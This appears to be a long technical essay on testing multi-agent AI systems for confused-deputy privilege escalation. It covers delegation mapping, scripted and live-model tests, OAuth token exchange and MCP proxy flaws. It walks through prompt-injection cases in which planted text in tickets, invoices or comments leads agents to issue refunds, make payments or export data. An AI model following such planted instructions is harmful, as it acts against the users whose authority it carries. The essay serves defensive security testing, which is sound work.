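- **Shared state.** One agent writes something that another later reads and obeys, such as a settings file, a memory entry or a staff handbook. GitHub Copilot reached Claude Code this way.

On a delegation map, a direct call needs an arrow in each direction because the reply enters the caller's context. Unit 42's research assistant used its reply to make the financial assistant buy shares.

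Maps of what agents set in motion often show only direct calls because people build them from code and execution logs. Huang (2025) describes these two sources in a guide for the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. A direct call usually appears in both because the caller's code names the recipient and the log records both agents under one task.

Connections through events are harder to see. The first agent's code contains a command to post a comment, while a separate configuration file, perhaps another team's, contains a rule that starts the second agent when a comment appears. Neither file needs to mention the other agent, and the logs show two tasks under two accounts. When agents are connected through shared state, such as a file, timing doesn't help link the tasks either, because the second agent may read the file days later during an unrelated job. Logs also cover only connections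 that agents have already used, and an attacker may be the first to use one.

Testers can find the missing edges by starting from resources instead of agents. For each resource an agent can write to, they list every agent that reads it or starts when it changes. A good inventory already records which agents read each resource and which ones its changes trigger.

Surapani and colleagues distinguish between two graphs, which helps explain the omission. The delegation graph records how authority passes between parties, and the provenance graph records where content came from and where it can flow. A comment that starts an agent with its own credentials passes it content but no authority, so the edge appears only in the provenance graph, and a tester who traces only authority will miss it.

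SEAgent, the defence in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, records messages and tool calls in a graph of this kind. But it clears the graph at the end of each round, so the graph alone would not connect a file one agent writes on Monday with an agent that follows its instructions on Wednesday. A tester's map has to cover connections between tasks as well as within them.

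### The check on each edge

The tester writes beside each edge the exact fact the software checks before allowing a request. "Authenticated" is too vague. For the adk-python gate, "the account that posted the comment is a collaborator" would be a useful entry because it makes the weakness easy to spot.

Some checks are only written in an agent's instructions, such as an order never to pay a new supplier. The OWASP AI Exchange does not count these as enforced against prompt injection, so the tester should treat the edge as open. An edge also stays open if the receiving agent only authenticates the sender, because the sender in a confused-deputy attack is usually genuine.

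### Subtracting what the author may already do

The search is a subtraction of one set of actions from another. For an input *i* and an author *a* who can write to it,

Candidates(*i*, *a*) = Reach(*i*) − Direct(*a*).

Reach(*i*) is the set of actions that text in *i* could cause. To compute it, the tester starts with every agent that reads the input, adds every agent that those agents can call, start or write instructions for, and repeats this until no new agents appear. The search stops only at checks that the author's text could not pass. Reach(*i*) contains every action available to the agents found. Direct(*a*) is the set of actions that the author may perform from the author's own account. Any action in Reach(*i*) but not in Direct(*a*) is a candidate escalation.

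The search for delegation paths assumes that a model will follow any instruction it reads. *Delegation Without Trust* similarly treats the attacker as fully in control of the model's output. This assumption exaggerates how often an attack would work, but it suits a search because an attacker could still use a path that the model refuses to take 99 times in 100.

The same formula covers both variants of the confused deputy. In the content-author variant, *a* is whoever can write the email, ticket or comment. In the unentitled-user variant, *i* is the user's own conversation with the agent and *a* is the user. Testers run the subtraction once for each input and each kind of author.

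The result depends on how precisely the tester describes each action. Anyone could comment on an adk-python pull request, so the subtraction would remove "post a comment" but keep "post a comment as adk-bot", the action that opened the gate. Each entry should name the operation, its object and the account that performs it.

### A small example with four agents

An invented system illustrates the method. A software company has four agents and lets customers submit support tickets. The agents have ten actions between them:

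| Agent | How ticket text can reach it | Actions | Open to the customer directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | Reads every ticket | Label the ticket; reply on the ticket | Reply on the ticket |
| Handbook | Direct call from the intake agent | Search help articles; edit the staff handbook | Search help articles |
| Billing | Event: starts when a ticket gets the "refund" label, then reads the ticket | Read any customer's payments; issue a refund | None |
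| Operations | Shared state: reads the staff handbook before each job | View service status; restart a service; create a staff account; export the customer database | View service status |

Each edge has a check that looks sensible, but a customer's text could pass all three. The handbook agent accepts calls only from the intake agent. The billing agent starts only if a staff account applied the label, but the intake agent uses a staff account. The operations agent takes jobs only from engineers, but it follows whatever the handbook prescribes for those jobs.

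The number of candidates depends on which edges the tester has drawn:

| Edges on the map | Reachable actions | Open to the customer directly | Candidate escalations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calls | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Direct calls and events | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| Direct calls, events and shared state | 10 | 3 | 7 |

A map that includes only calls shows two reachable actions, labelling the ticket and editing the handbook, and both look minor. Adding the event to the map shows that other customers' payments and the refund are also reachable. Adding the handbook shows that restarting a service, creating a staff account and exporting the database are too.

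The tester then has to decide which of the candidate actions the customer is entitled to cause, which is the condition Gallo adds to the formal definition. Customers are supposed to cause labels. They may also be entitled to a refund or to an answer about their own payments, so the refund test needs a customer who is owed nothing, and the payments test needs a request about somebody else's payments. The other four actions are escalations if the attack works. No algorithm can do this sorting, because it depends on what the company wants customers to be able to do.

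The OWASP AI Exchange suggests ranking findings by how much an agent can do unsupervised, whether the effect persists between sessions, whether it can spread to other agents, and whether anyone can undo it. Editing the handbook ranks high because the edit persists and reaches every later operations job. It is also the best step to fix, since stopping the handbook agent from editing during tasks that begin with a ticket reduces the candidates from seven to three.

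For the unentitled-user variant, suppose a trainee is allowed to chat with the billing agent, and the chat can lead to two actions, reading payment records and issuing refunds. Trainees can already read the records themselves but cannot issue refunds, so the refund is the only candidate for an escalation.

The search takes the union of the powers of all the agents on a path. *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution* (2026) proposes limiting a path's authority to the intersection, meaning the tools that every agent on the path may use. The intake and billing agents have no tools in common, so this rule would block the improper refund. It would also block a refund that the company owes, unless someone added the refund tool to the intake agent's authority. The gap between the union and the intersection is a rough measure of how much a system relies on agents using their powers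 on each other's behalf.

### Replacing the model with a script

An attack along a candidate path can fail because the model never makes the request or because the permission layer, the software that allows or refuses each action, rejects it. A test of the whole system may not show which happened, so it helps to test the permission layer separately.

To prove an escalation, the tester replaces the agent's model with a short script that always makes the forbidden request. The tester leaves everything else in place, including the agent's credentials and connections, and checks whether the tool executes the call. *Delegation Without Trust* used this method on LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and the out-of-scope calls went through. In the example system, the script would replace the billing agent's model and request a refund for a customer who is owed nothing.

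Permission software normally gives the same answer each time, so one run per case is usually enough, and a tester can cover many combinations of user, action and object. Each forbidden request needs a similar permitted request for comparison. If the billing agent cannot issue a legitimate refund either, the forbidden request may have failed only because the test credential had expired. The OWASP AI Exchange recommends confirming that controls work under normal conditions before attacking them.

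A simpler test skips the agent and sends the request straight to the tool. In the exercise Bishop Fox describes, an attacker could send privileged commands directly to the tool server. The tester should try this with an outsider's credential and again with the agent's. If the outsider's credential works, the tool lacks access control and the attacker doesn't need a deputy. If only the agent's works, the system's safety depends on who can influence the agent.

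Scripts can also measure how much a compromised agent could do. *Delegation Without Trust* generated 2,000 random delegations in a synthetic system with 8,100 combinations of tool and resource. A compromised sub-agent that held the original bearer token could always reach all 8,100, because the test set-up gave that token access to everything. When a broker issued a narrower token at each hop, the sub-agent could reach an average of 1.5. The more useful finding is that the number it could reach with narrowed tokens depended on the task, not on the size of the system. The paper comes from VotalAI, which sells security software for agents.

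Testing the content-author variant takes two scripted runs. In both, the script reads an invoice and then requests a payment that the user is entitled to make. In the first run the user asked for the payment, and in the second the instruction to pay appears only in the invoice. If the tool pays both times, the permission layer is not using provenance, and only the model's judgement protects the user from instructions in the invoice.

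### Running the real model many times

The other test measures how often the real model makes the forbidden request. The OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to use the same model version, prompts, tools and permissions as in production, and to insert the text through the route an outsider would use. In the example system, the tester would submit a ticket instead of pasting text into the agent's context, because filters along the way might block or change the text.

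Because models behave randomly, the OWASP AI Exchange wants findings to include a success rate instead of a single pass or fail. A rate of zero is easy to misread. Suppose that an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each run, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no successes in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of *p* at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

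(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*.

A hundred runs without a success are therefore consistent with a true success rate as high as about 3%, and a thousand with one as high as about 0.3%. Even small rates matter because an attacker who can submit tickets freely gets many attempts. If each ticket has a 1% chance of working, 300 tickets give about a 95% chance of at least one success. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a success.

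NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, lists two of the manual's measures that fit this distinction. Attack success rate is the share of attempts that work. Pass@k normally means the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works, which is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ if the attempts are independent and each works with probability *p*. Pass@k is closer to what an operator needs to know about an input that anyone can use repeatedly.

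The 3/*n* bound applies only to the kinds of text tested. In Lisichkin's replica of adk-python, the triage agent ignored the first planted instructions but followed a version that fitted the project's guidelines. A thousand clean runs of the first version would have been little evidence about the second. Testers therefore need to vary the text and adapt it to the system, as an attacker would. They should also test long conversations separately from single messages, because a model that refuses on the first turn may comply by the tenth, according to the OWASP AI Exchange.

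Some popular testing software tests only the model's behaviour. PyRIT, an open-source tool from Microsoft, sends a model sequences of adversarial prompts and scores the replies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) explains that PyRIT has no built-in representation of authorisation or tool execution, so any role or permission in its tests is simulated. If a tester tells a model that its administrator role has expired and the model refuses an administrator's task, the refusal shows how the model behaves but not whether any software withdrew the role. The evaluation sometimes blurs this distinction. One of its suggested tests uses PyRIT's logs to verify that role boundaries hold, although those logs record prompts and responses.

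The two tests are most useful together. If the script succeeds but the model refuses in every live run, only the model's behaviour blocks the path, and a new model or a better-worded attack could open it. If the permission layer blocks the script, the model's refusal rate matters much less for that action. Live runs can also reveal routes missing from the tester's map, such as those ServiceNow's agents could take when planted text told them to look for help.

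### Four checks at every hop

A path may have several hops, and an end-to-end test will not always show which one is at fault, so testers should check four things at each hop.

To check which identity a tool sees, the tester makes the same request as two users with different rights and compares the tool's own records, because the agent's account of whom it is working for is not good evidence. If the records show the same service account both times and nothing else about the user, the hop fails this check.

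To check whether the scope narrowed, the tester compares the permissions each agent received with those it passed on, then scripts the second agent to use a permission that its part of the task doesn't need. The tester should also try to widen a credential. *Delegation Without Trust* tested its own broker with attacks that included removing restrictions from a token, exchanging a token for a broader one, and delegating a token that the agent did not hold.

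Narrowing can also fail when an agent has several tasks at once. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a proposed security model, ties each request to the delegation path that supports it and does not let an agent silently combine permissions from unrelated paths. A tester can check whether an agent combines permissions this way by giving it a read-only task from one user and an editing task from another, then scripting an edit within the read-only task.

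**Testers check whether revocation takes effect mid-task.** The tester pauses a script between two hops, withdraws the user's permission and lets the script continue. The later action should fail. It may succeed if the next agent already holds a token that stays valid until it expires, so the tester should try tokens derived from the revoked one as well as the original. For shared state, the OWASP AI Exchange recommends restricting a source document and then checking that the search index and its caches have restricted it too.

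Testers check whether the log names the original user by starting from the tool's record of an action and trying to trace the chain back to the person who began it. An entry that names only the last agent fails this test. Even a complete chain of users and agents may not explain a content-author attack, because Bishop Fox notes that the victim's name appears on every log entry in such an attack. The log therefore also needs to identify the text that led to the action. Testers should then try to alter or suppress the log using the agent's own permissions.

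### Evidence that proves an escalation

A screenshot of an agent doing something surprising is weak evidence, because the author might have been entitled to the action or the agent might have done it anyway. A convincing record has four parts, which roughly follow the formal definition of a confused deputy:

1. The system refuses when the author requests the action directly.
2. The tool's own records show that the privileged agent performed the action during the test.
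3. The action does not happen when the tester repeats the same task without the planted text.
4. The instructions of the person who started the task show that this person did not ask for the action.

In the variant where the user isn't entitled to the result, their request replaces the planted text, and the fourth part becomes proof that nobody entitled to the result approved it.

With a live model, the third part is a comparison of rates. If the action occurred in 12 of 50 runs with the planted text and in none of 50 runs without it, the text very probably caused the action. The 50 runs without the text would still be consistent with a background rate of up to about 6%, but that is far below the 24% observed with it.

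The record should also include the model and software versions, the steps needed to reproduce the attack, and whether the test ran on the live system or a copy. Testers can usually prove the escalation with a harmless action, such as a one-cent refund to a test account. They should also list the edges they did not test, so that readers don't assume those edges are safe. The OWASP AI Exchange treats such gaps in coverage as findings.

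### What the published guides ask for

The Cloud Security Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), for which Huang was the lead author, is the most detailed of the published guides on tests between agents. Red teaming means attacking a system in order to find its weaknesses. The guide covers twelve categories of threat, four of which bear directly on delegation. Each mixes steps that a tester could carry out tomorrow with aims that still need a procedure:

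| Section of the guide | Concrete steps | Aims without a full procedure |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1 Authorisation and control | Give an agent a task that needs elevated rights, use the rights for something else, then check whether they end with the task | Detect "abnormal" changes of role; prevent unauthorised communication between agents |
| 4.6 Impact chain | Simulate the theft of a low-privilege agent's credentials and try them on connected systems | Confirm that permissions between systems are suitably restricted |
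| 4.9 Multi-agent exploitation | Use one agent's trusted credentials to send commands to others; forge a known agent's identity | Have agents withdraw trust from each other as behaviour changes |
| 4.12 Untraceability | Perform actions through an agent and trace them back to the responsible user | Follow every action that an agent sets off in other tools |

Section 4.1 also covers permissions that accumulate along a chain. Testers create a series of linked tasks with different requirements and check whether an agent carries rights from one into the next. To test role inheritance, they give an agent several roles in turn and check whether the boundaries between them hold. The guide illustrates these tests with instructions typed directly to the agent, such as a request to keep administrator rights after a job. A refusal could come from either the model or the permission layer, so a scripted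 version would give a clearer result.

Section 4.9 includes a confused-deputy test, in which the tester uses a compromised agent to send requests that exploit another agent's greater privileges. The test suits the smart-lock attack, in which the attacker supplied an agent. It fits the ServiceNow and adk-python attacks less well, because those attackers controlled only some text. Huang and the other contributors also want agents to tell legitimate requests from spoofed ones, but the agents in those two attacks sent genuine requests.

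The guide gives more detail on the return path from sub-agents to an orchestrator. Testers first work out how the orchestrator uses the replies, for example to update its memory or its plan. They then send replies containing misleading facts or embedded instructions, and check whether any software examines the replies' content and source. Section 4.7 covers one form of shared state, a common knowledge base. Testers change an entry in it and follow the effect from agent to agent. The guide has no separate test for events that start another agent.

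Section 4.12 describes tracing the tools that agents activate as the most complex part of the work, because no generic method covers every type of tool and action. The guide also places threat modelling, the systematic study of who could attack what, outside its scope. It therefore gives testers little help in finding a path, though it offers many tests to run once they have found one.

OWASP's newer documents include the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, the second version of *Securing Agentic Applications* and version 1.0 of the *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, all listed in its *Resources Library*. OWASP (2025) released the agentic Top 10 in December 2025. Its third entry, ASI03, covers the abuse of identity and privilege. *OWASP ASI03*, a summary by the security vendor PointGuard AI, treats unrestricted inheritance of permissions and confused deputies between agents as central to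 that entry. The Top 10 helps a tester decide which risks to look for, but it does not provide a test procedure.

The OWASP AI Exchange is more concrete about individual controls. It tells testers to send crafted calls to the access-control layer without going through the model, and to query a document index with different users' credentials. It gives much less detail on delegation chains, naming privilege escalation through them as something to test and referring readers to the Cloud Security Alliance's guide for the main method.

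The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual*, which OWASP opened for public comment in mid-2026, does more to help testers find paths. According to NeuralTrust, in one of its eight phases testers map every point where someone can reach or influence a system, along with the trust boundaries, data flows and safeguards. They then match known threats to the map to produce a test plan. A later phase covers escalation, and in the last phase testers turn each successful attack into a regression test, which the organisation repeats when the system changes. Repeating the tests is particularly important for delegation paths, because a new label rule or a shared folder can create a new path even if the agents themselves haven't changed.

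## The case for carrying the user's identity through every hop

If a tool receives only the agent's identity, it cannot apply the permissions of the user who made the request. Many engineers who design login and access systems consider this the main fault to fix. They want every request to carry the user's identity so that each service can apply that user's permissions. Users could not then gain extra access by going through an agent with more permissions than they have.

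Schwenkschuster, Kasselman and colleagues (2026) set out a way to carry the user's identity between organisations in *OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining Across Domains*. They argue that a service needs information about on whose behalf a request began and what authorisation was granted before it decides on access. It may also need a list of the other services that handled the request. The problem is older than agents, but Duende Software's *OAuth Identity Chaining, Transaction Tokens & HITL* (2026) reports that agents have made it more common and more pressing.

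### Token exchange, step by step

Most of this work builds on OAuth, a standard that lets a person give a program access to a service without sharing their password. An authorisation server issues an access token to the program, which presents it to the service. Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, signed lists of facts called claims. The `sub` claim identifies the token's subject, usually the user. The `aud` claim, short for audience, identifies the service that should accept the token, and `scope` lists the permissions it grants.

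When one agent calls another, the second agent needs a token too. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *RFC 8693*, define OAuth Token Exchange, a standard from January 2020 that lets a program trade one token for another. In the invoice example, the orchestrator could use it like this before calling the payments agent:

1. The orchestrator proves its own identity to the authorisation server.
2. It submits a subject token, which identifies the user, and an actor token, which identifies the orchestrator.
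3. It names the payments agent as the recipient and lists the permissions it wants.
4. The authorisation server validates both tokens and checks whether its policy lets this orchestrator act for this user.
5. The server issues a new token, and the orchestrator sends it to the payments agent with the request.

The standard lets an operator skip the first step, but Jones and colleagues warn that this lets anyone who steals a token exchange it for others. For the check in step 4, the server can use a claim called `may_act`, which identifies a party that may act for the subject. If the claim in the user's token names only the orchestrator, a server that enforces it will refuse an exchange by any other agent.

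The actor token is optional, and without one the new token identifies only the user. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation, because the receiving service cannot tell the agent from the user. With an actor token, the server can issue a token that identifies the user in `sub` and the agent in an `act` claim. They call this delegation, and the result is an on-behalf-of token. The server chooses which kind to issue, so an agent that supplies an actor token may still receive a token that identifies only the user.

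### The tokens in the invoice example

Maria, the user in the invoice example, signs in before she types her request, so the authorisation server gives the orchestrator a token that covers everything it may ever do for her. The tokens below omit the issuer, expiry time and signature.

Maria's session gives the orchestrator this token:

```
{
  "aud": "orchestrator",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "mail.read payments.create",
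  "may_act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
}
```

Maria asks for a summary of the week's invoices. The orchestrator exchanges its token for one that the mail agent will accept, and asks only for permission to read mail:

```
{
  "aud": "mail-agent",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "mail-agent" }
}
```

The mail agent makes another exchange to reach the mail server. It becomes the current actor, and the orchestrator moves one level down:

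```
{
  "aud": "mail-server",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "mail.read",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The mail agent reads the invoice with the planted instruction and reports an outstanding payment. The orchestrator goes back to its original token and exchanges it for one addressed to the payments agent:

```
{
  "aud": "payments-agent",
  "sub": "maria",
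  "scope": "payments.create",
  "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" },
  "may_act": { "sub": "payments-agent" }
}
```

Finally, the payments agent gets a token for the payment system:

```
{
  "aud": "payment-system",
  "sub": "maria",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "orchestrator" }
  }
}
```

The payment system reads `sub` and applies Maria's limit of 10,000 euros, so it accepts the invoice payment of 4,800 euros but would refuse one of 12,000 euros.

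The last token doesn't list the mail agent or the sender of the invoice. The mail agent passed text back to the orchestrator but never delegated authority to it, so the mail agent isn't in the delegation chain that leads to the payment. A complete and accurate record of who acted for Maria can therefore omit the agent that brought in the attacker's instruction.

### Earlier actors and the width of the scope

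When deciding on access, the standard requires a service to consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors, recorded in nested `act` claims, are "informational only". The payment system may therefore have a rule that Maria can pay through the payments agent but not through the mail agent. However, it must not refuse a payment because the orchestrator is among the earlier actors.

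In this design the authorisation server controls who joins the chain by approving or refusing each exchange, and the service at the end relies on its decisions. *chain splicing writeup*, a document circulated on a mailing list, points out that the standard does not require a signature for each delegation step, so the authorisation server can sign the finished token without a signed statement from the orchestrator that it handed the task to the payments agent. Unless a deployment adds such statements, the nested names are only as reliable as the server that compiled them, so they are useful to an investigator but weak grounds for granting access.

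The standard also doesn't require scope to narrow. Jones and colleagues say that the new token "might be" narrower, and suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to reduce abuse, but both worked examples in their appendix return a token with the same scope as the original. The standard doesn't forbid a wider scope either, so the authorisation server's own policy has to prevent it. In the invoice example, the orchestrator chose to ask for `mail.read` alone, but a careless one could have asked for both permissions. *Delegation Without Trust* therefore gives token exchange credit for recording the delegation chain but only partial credit for narrowing authority.

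Revocation has a similar gap, because cancelling the original token does not automatically cancel the tokens that agents obtained by exchanging it. If the company withdraws Maria's right to make payments while the task is running, a payment system that looks up her current rights will refuse the payment, but one that relies on the token's scope will keep accepting the token until it expires. One example token in the standard expires after 60 seconds, but two others last an hour, long enough for an agent to do a great deal.

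### Tokens that work in only one place

A scope describes what a program may do, but often not where. A token with permission to read might work at several services, and any of them could use the token it received at the others. *RFC 8707* (Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig) defines a `resource` parameter, in which the program states where it will use the token. The authorisation server can then restrict the token's audience (`aud`) to that service, and other services that check `aud` will reject it.

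The restriction matters more when a token has several scopes, because the token permits each scope at every service that accepts it. Suppose an agent needs to read mail and to delete duplicate files from an archive. A single token with the scopes "read" and "delete", valid at both services, also lets the agent delete mail and read the archive. Two tokens, each with one scope and one audience, would give it only the two permissions it needs.

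Campbell and colleagues encourage programs to request one resource at a time. When a service holds data for many customers, they also recommend using an address that identifies the customer. Otherwise, one customer could use a token to reach another's data on the same service.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) adopted this parameter early. Its June 2025 revision required client programs to state the intended server in both authorisation and token requests (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Under the revision of 28 July 2026, which WorkOS (2026) describes as still current in September, a server that calls another service must not forward the token it received from its client (Model Context Protocol, *Authorization Security Considerations*, 2026). It needs a separate token from the other service's authorisation server.

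This can look odd next to the aim of carrying the user's identity through every hop. But Maria's identity and Maria's token are different things. Token exchange passes on her identity in a new token each time, whereas passthrough sends the same token to services that were never meant to accept it. Model Context Protocol gives several reasons for the ban:

- A client could take the token straight to the other service and avoid the MCP server's request limits and monitoring.
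- The MCP server may be unable to tell its clients apart, and the other service's logs may show the wrong source for a request.
- A thief with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a route for extracting data.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who compromises one of them can reach the rest.

The ban on token passthrough does not settle whose identity the new token should carry. A server could discard Maria's token, call the payment system with its own standing account, and still comply with the ban. The payment system would then receive no information about Maria. To get the benefit that identity engineers want, the operator has to combine the ban with token exchange or something like it. Authorisation is also optional in MCP, according to Model Context Protocol (2025), so a server can comply with the protocol without using tokens.

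### Confused deputies in MCP proxy servers

The protocol's own documentation uses "confused deputy" for an attack on proxy servers, which connect MCP clients to an outside service such as a file store. The outside service knows the proxy by one fixed client ID, no matter how many client programs are using it. Model Context Protocol lists four conditions that together make the attack possible:

1. The proxy uses this fixed ID with the outside service's authorisation server.
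2. New client programs can register with the proxy automatically.
3. The outside authorisation server leaves a cookie in the user's browser after the first approval and uses it to skip the approval screen later.
4. The proxy does not ask the user to approve each client program before it forwards a request.

The attack starts after the user has approved the proxy for legitimate work. An attacker registers a program with the proxy and sends the user a link that starts an authorisation request for that program. When the user clicks it, the outside server finds the cookie, recognises the proxy's ID and skips the approval screen. The proxy then sends an authorisation code to the address the attacker registered. The attacker exchanges the code for a token and can use the outside service as the user.

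The user's identity was correct at every step, but the outside server could not distinguish between the programs using the proxy, so it applied an approval given for one program to another. When several programs share a deputy, the check therefore needs the program's identity as well as the user's.

To fix this, the proxy should keep a record of the programs each user has approved and show its own consent page before it contacts the outside server. The page must identify the program, the permissions it requests and the address that will receive the code. The July 2026 revision requires proxies that use a fixed ID to get consent for each automatically registered client.

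This kind of flaw has turned up in deployed products. Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* reports several vulnerabilities in remote MCP servers run by well-known organisations, where one click on a malicious link could let an attacker take over a user's account. The company found the flaws, disclosed them to the organisations, and traced them to proxies with a shared client ID that handled consent badly and did not tie the authorisation process to the user's browser session.

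### Standards work in 2025 and 2026

Token exchange provides a format for two identities but leaves many decisions to each operator. Engineers have spent much of the past two years trying to settle those decisions, mainly at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards. Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, but it has no official standing. A working group may adopt and develop a draft, which a steering group must then approve before it can be published as a standard.

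The most advanced proposal is identity chaining, by Schwenkschuster and colleagues. Suppose an outside bank runs Maria's payment system and doesn't accept tokens from her company. The payments agent would ask the company's authorisation server for a signed statement addressed to the bank's authorisation server. It would then exchange that statement for a token that the bank accepts and that still identifies Maria. The IETF records strong support for the draft and many implementations, including one in version 26.5 of the identity server Keycloak.

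*Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token that carries the user's identity, the software's identity and the authorisation context along the whole chain of calls inside one organisation's systems. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) extends the design to agents, and an earlier version of that draft uses the `act` field to identify the agent. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) describes how one application can get access to another through an identity provider that the other already trusts for single sign-on.

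*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) proposes on-behalf-of authorisation for a step that none of those designs focuses on, when a user agrees to let a particular agent act. It adds a `requested_actor` parameter that identifies the agent in the authorisation request, so that the user can see its name on the consent screen. WorkOS, which sells login software, considers this the missing piece. It reports that Microsoft already has on-behalf-of tokens for agents in production, but that they are specific to its own products.

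Other individual drafts try to repair particular weaknesses in token exchange:

- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and validating a delegation path across several exchanges. They define six ways to do it, which differ partly in how much of the path a service gets to see.
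- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent actors across different kinds of token, and to mark what type of entity each actor is.
- Kumar (2026), in *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization*, adds the narrowing of authority through token exchange.
- Zhu, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework*, combine several OAuth extensions to cover identity across organisations, evidence of consent and delegation over several hops.

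Outside the IETF, the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, published a white paper on agent identity in October 2025. According to Darinor's *Your Agent Is Impersonating You* (2026), the white paper recommends that agents act under delegated authority instead of impersonating users. No product has to follow this advice.

| Work | Authors or body | Status | Date of latest version |
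|---|---|---|---|
| Identity chaining | Schwenkschuster and colleagues | In the publication queue on 21 August 2026, as a Proposed Standard | 19 July 2026 |
| Transaction tokens | Tulshibagwale and colleagues | Working-group consensus on 21 August 2026; submission to the steering group planned for December 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Access between applications through a shared identity provider | Parecki and colleagues | Working-group draft | 21 May 2026 |
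| On-behalf-of authorisation for AI agents | Thilina and Dissanayaka | Individual draft; expired 26 February 2026 | 25 August 2025 |
| Transaction tokens for agents | Raut | Individual draft; expiry date 23 November 2026 | 22 May 2026 |
| Actor profile | McGuinness | Individual draft; expiry date 1 November 2026 | 30 April 2026 |
| Verifiable actor chains | Prasad and colleagues | Individual draft; expiry date 17 December 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
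| Profile for delegated agent authorisation | Kumar | Individual draft; expiry date 3 March 2027 | 30 August 2026 |
| Integration framework | Zhu and colleagues | Individual draft; expiry date 7 January 2027 | 6 July 2026 |
| Paper on agent identity | OpenID Foundation | White paper | October 2025 |

The general methods for moving a user's identity between services are close to finished, but the drafts for agents are all individual drafts that no working group has adopted. An organisation can build a version of the invoice tokens today with the 2020 standard, but it will have to invent its own rules for narrowing scopes and validating long chains, and these may not match another organisation's rules.

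### Requests the user has no right to make

The best argument for carrying the user's identity is that it prevents the unentitled-user variant of the confused deputy. Gallo proved that a permission check needs some information about where a request came from, and the `sub` claim supplies it. When the employee without access to salary records asks an agent for everyone's pay, the HR database receives the employee's identity and refuses the request, whatever access the agent has for other work.

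A database that checks the employee's rights itself refuses every request that exceeds them, whatever the model does, provided that its access rules are right and every route to the data goes through the check. Models in *SudoBench*, by contrast, still failed many such cases after learning what the user was allowed to do.

Carrying the user's identity through every hop can also block legitimate work. A customer who is owed a refund has no permission to issue one in the billing system, so if the system applied only the customer's permissions, it would refuse a refund that the company wants to pay. ServiceNow handles such tasks by running the agent under the agent's own account, which brings back the confused-deputy problem.

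An on-behalf-of token allows a better access decision, because the service can consider both the user named in `sub` and the current actor. The billing system could let customers receive refunds through the billing agent, but only on their own purchases and up to a set amount. Someone still has to write that rule, and it has to specify what customers may have an agent do for them rather than what they may do directly.

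A token that identifies both the user and the agent also makes actions attributable. Darinor gives the example of an agent that uses an employee's token and follows an instruction on a web page to export a customer list at two in the morning. The logs show a legitimate employee running a legitimate export, with no sign that a machine did it unattended. If the token also identified the agent in an `act` claim and the logs recorded it, they would show both the employee and the agent. An investigator could then check what else the agent did, and the company could disable the agent without locking out the employee.

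These two benefits come from different token claims. Impersonation is enough to stop Maria from paying 12,000 euros, because the token carries her identity and therefore her limit. Only delegation records that an agent made the request. An organisation that says its agents "run as the user" may therefore enforce the user's limits without recording that an agent acted.

### Requests the user could have made

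Carrying the user's identity does not stop an outsider from steering an agent towards an action the user is authorized to take. *Delegation Without Trust*, which builds its own defence partly on token exchange, acknowledges this in its definition of a confused deputy: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The invoice tokens do not show that Maria asked only for a summary, or that the instruction to pay came from a stranger.

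The exposure grows with the user's privileges, as in the ServiceNow attack, where the agents ran as an administrator. Applying the user's permissions therefore protects an organisation from users with few privileges, but it does much less to protect users with many, whose agents are the most useful to an attacker.

Surapani and colleagues make a related distinction between knowing which agent sent a request and knowing that the agent may perform that action for this person and this task. An on-behalf-of token identifies the person, but it identifies the task only as far as its scope describes it. In the example, the scope `payments.create` covers every payment that Maria could make.

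Jones and colleagues acknowledge that abuse is a concern whenever one party receives another's rights, so they suggest short lifetimes and limited scopes. A short lifetime would not have helped Maria, because the payments agent uses its token within seconds. Limiting the orchestrator's first token to `mail.read` would have helped, but the authorisation server issued that token before Maria typed her request, so it could not base the scope on her wanting only a summary.

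## The case for permissions that can only shrink

Maria's on-behalf-of token identified her correctly but still let a stranger spend her money, because it covered every payment she could make. Engineers who favour capabilities think the payment system needed information about the task. The token showed who was asking, but not whether the task included paying anyone. These engineers would give each task a capability token, a credential that lists what the task may do and that no agent can widen when passing it on. The documentation for Biscuit, a format for such tokens, adds the practical argument that an identity may mean nothing to the service making the decision.

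An operating system such as Hardy's KeyKOS can protect capabilities by keeping them where programs cannot alter them. But agents send credentials to each other as strings, often between companies, so cryptography has to provide the protection.

### How a macaroon shrinks

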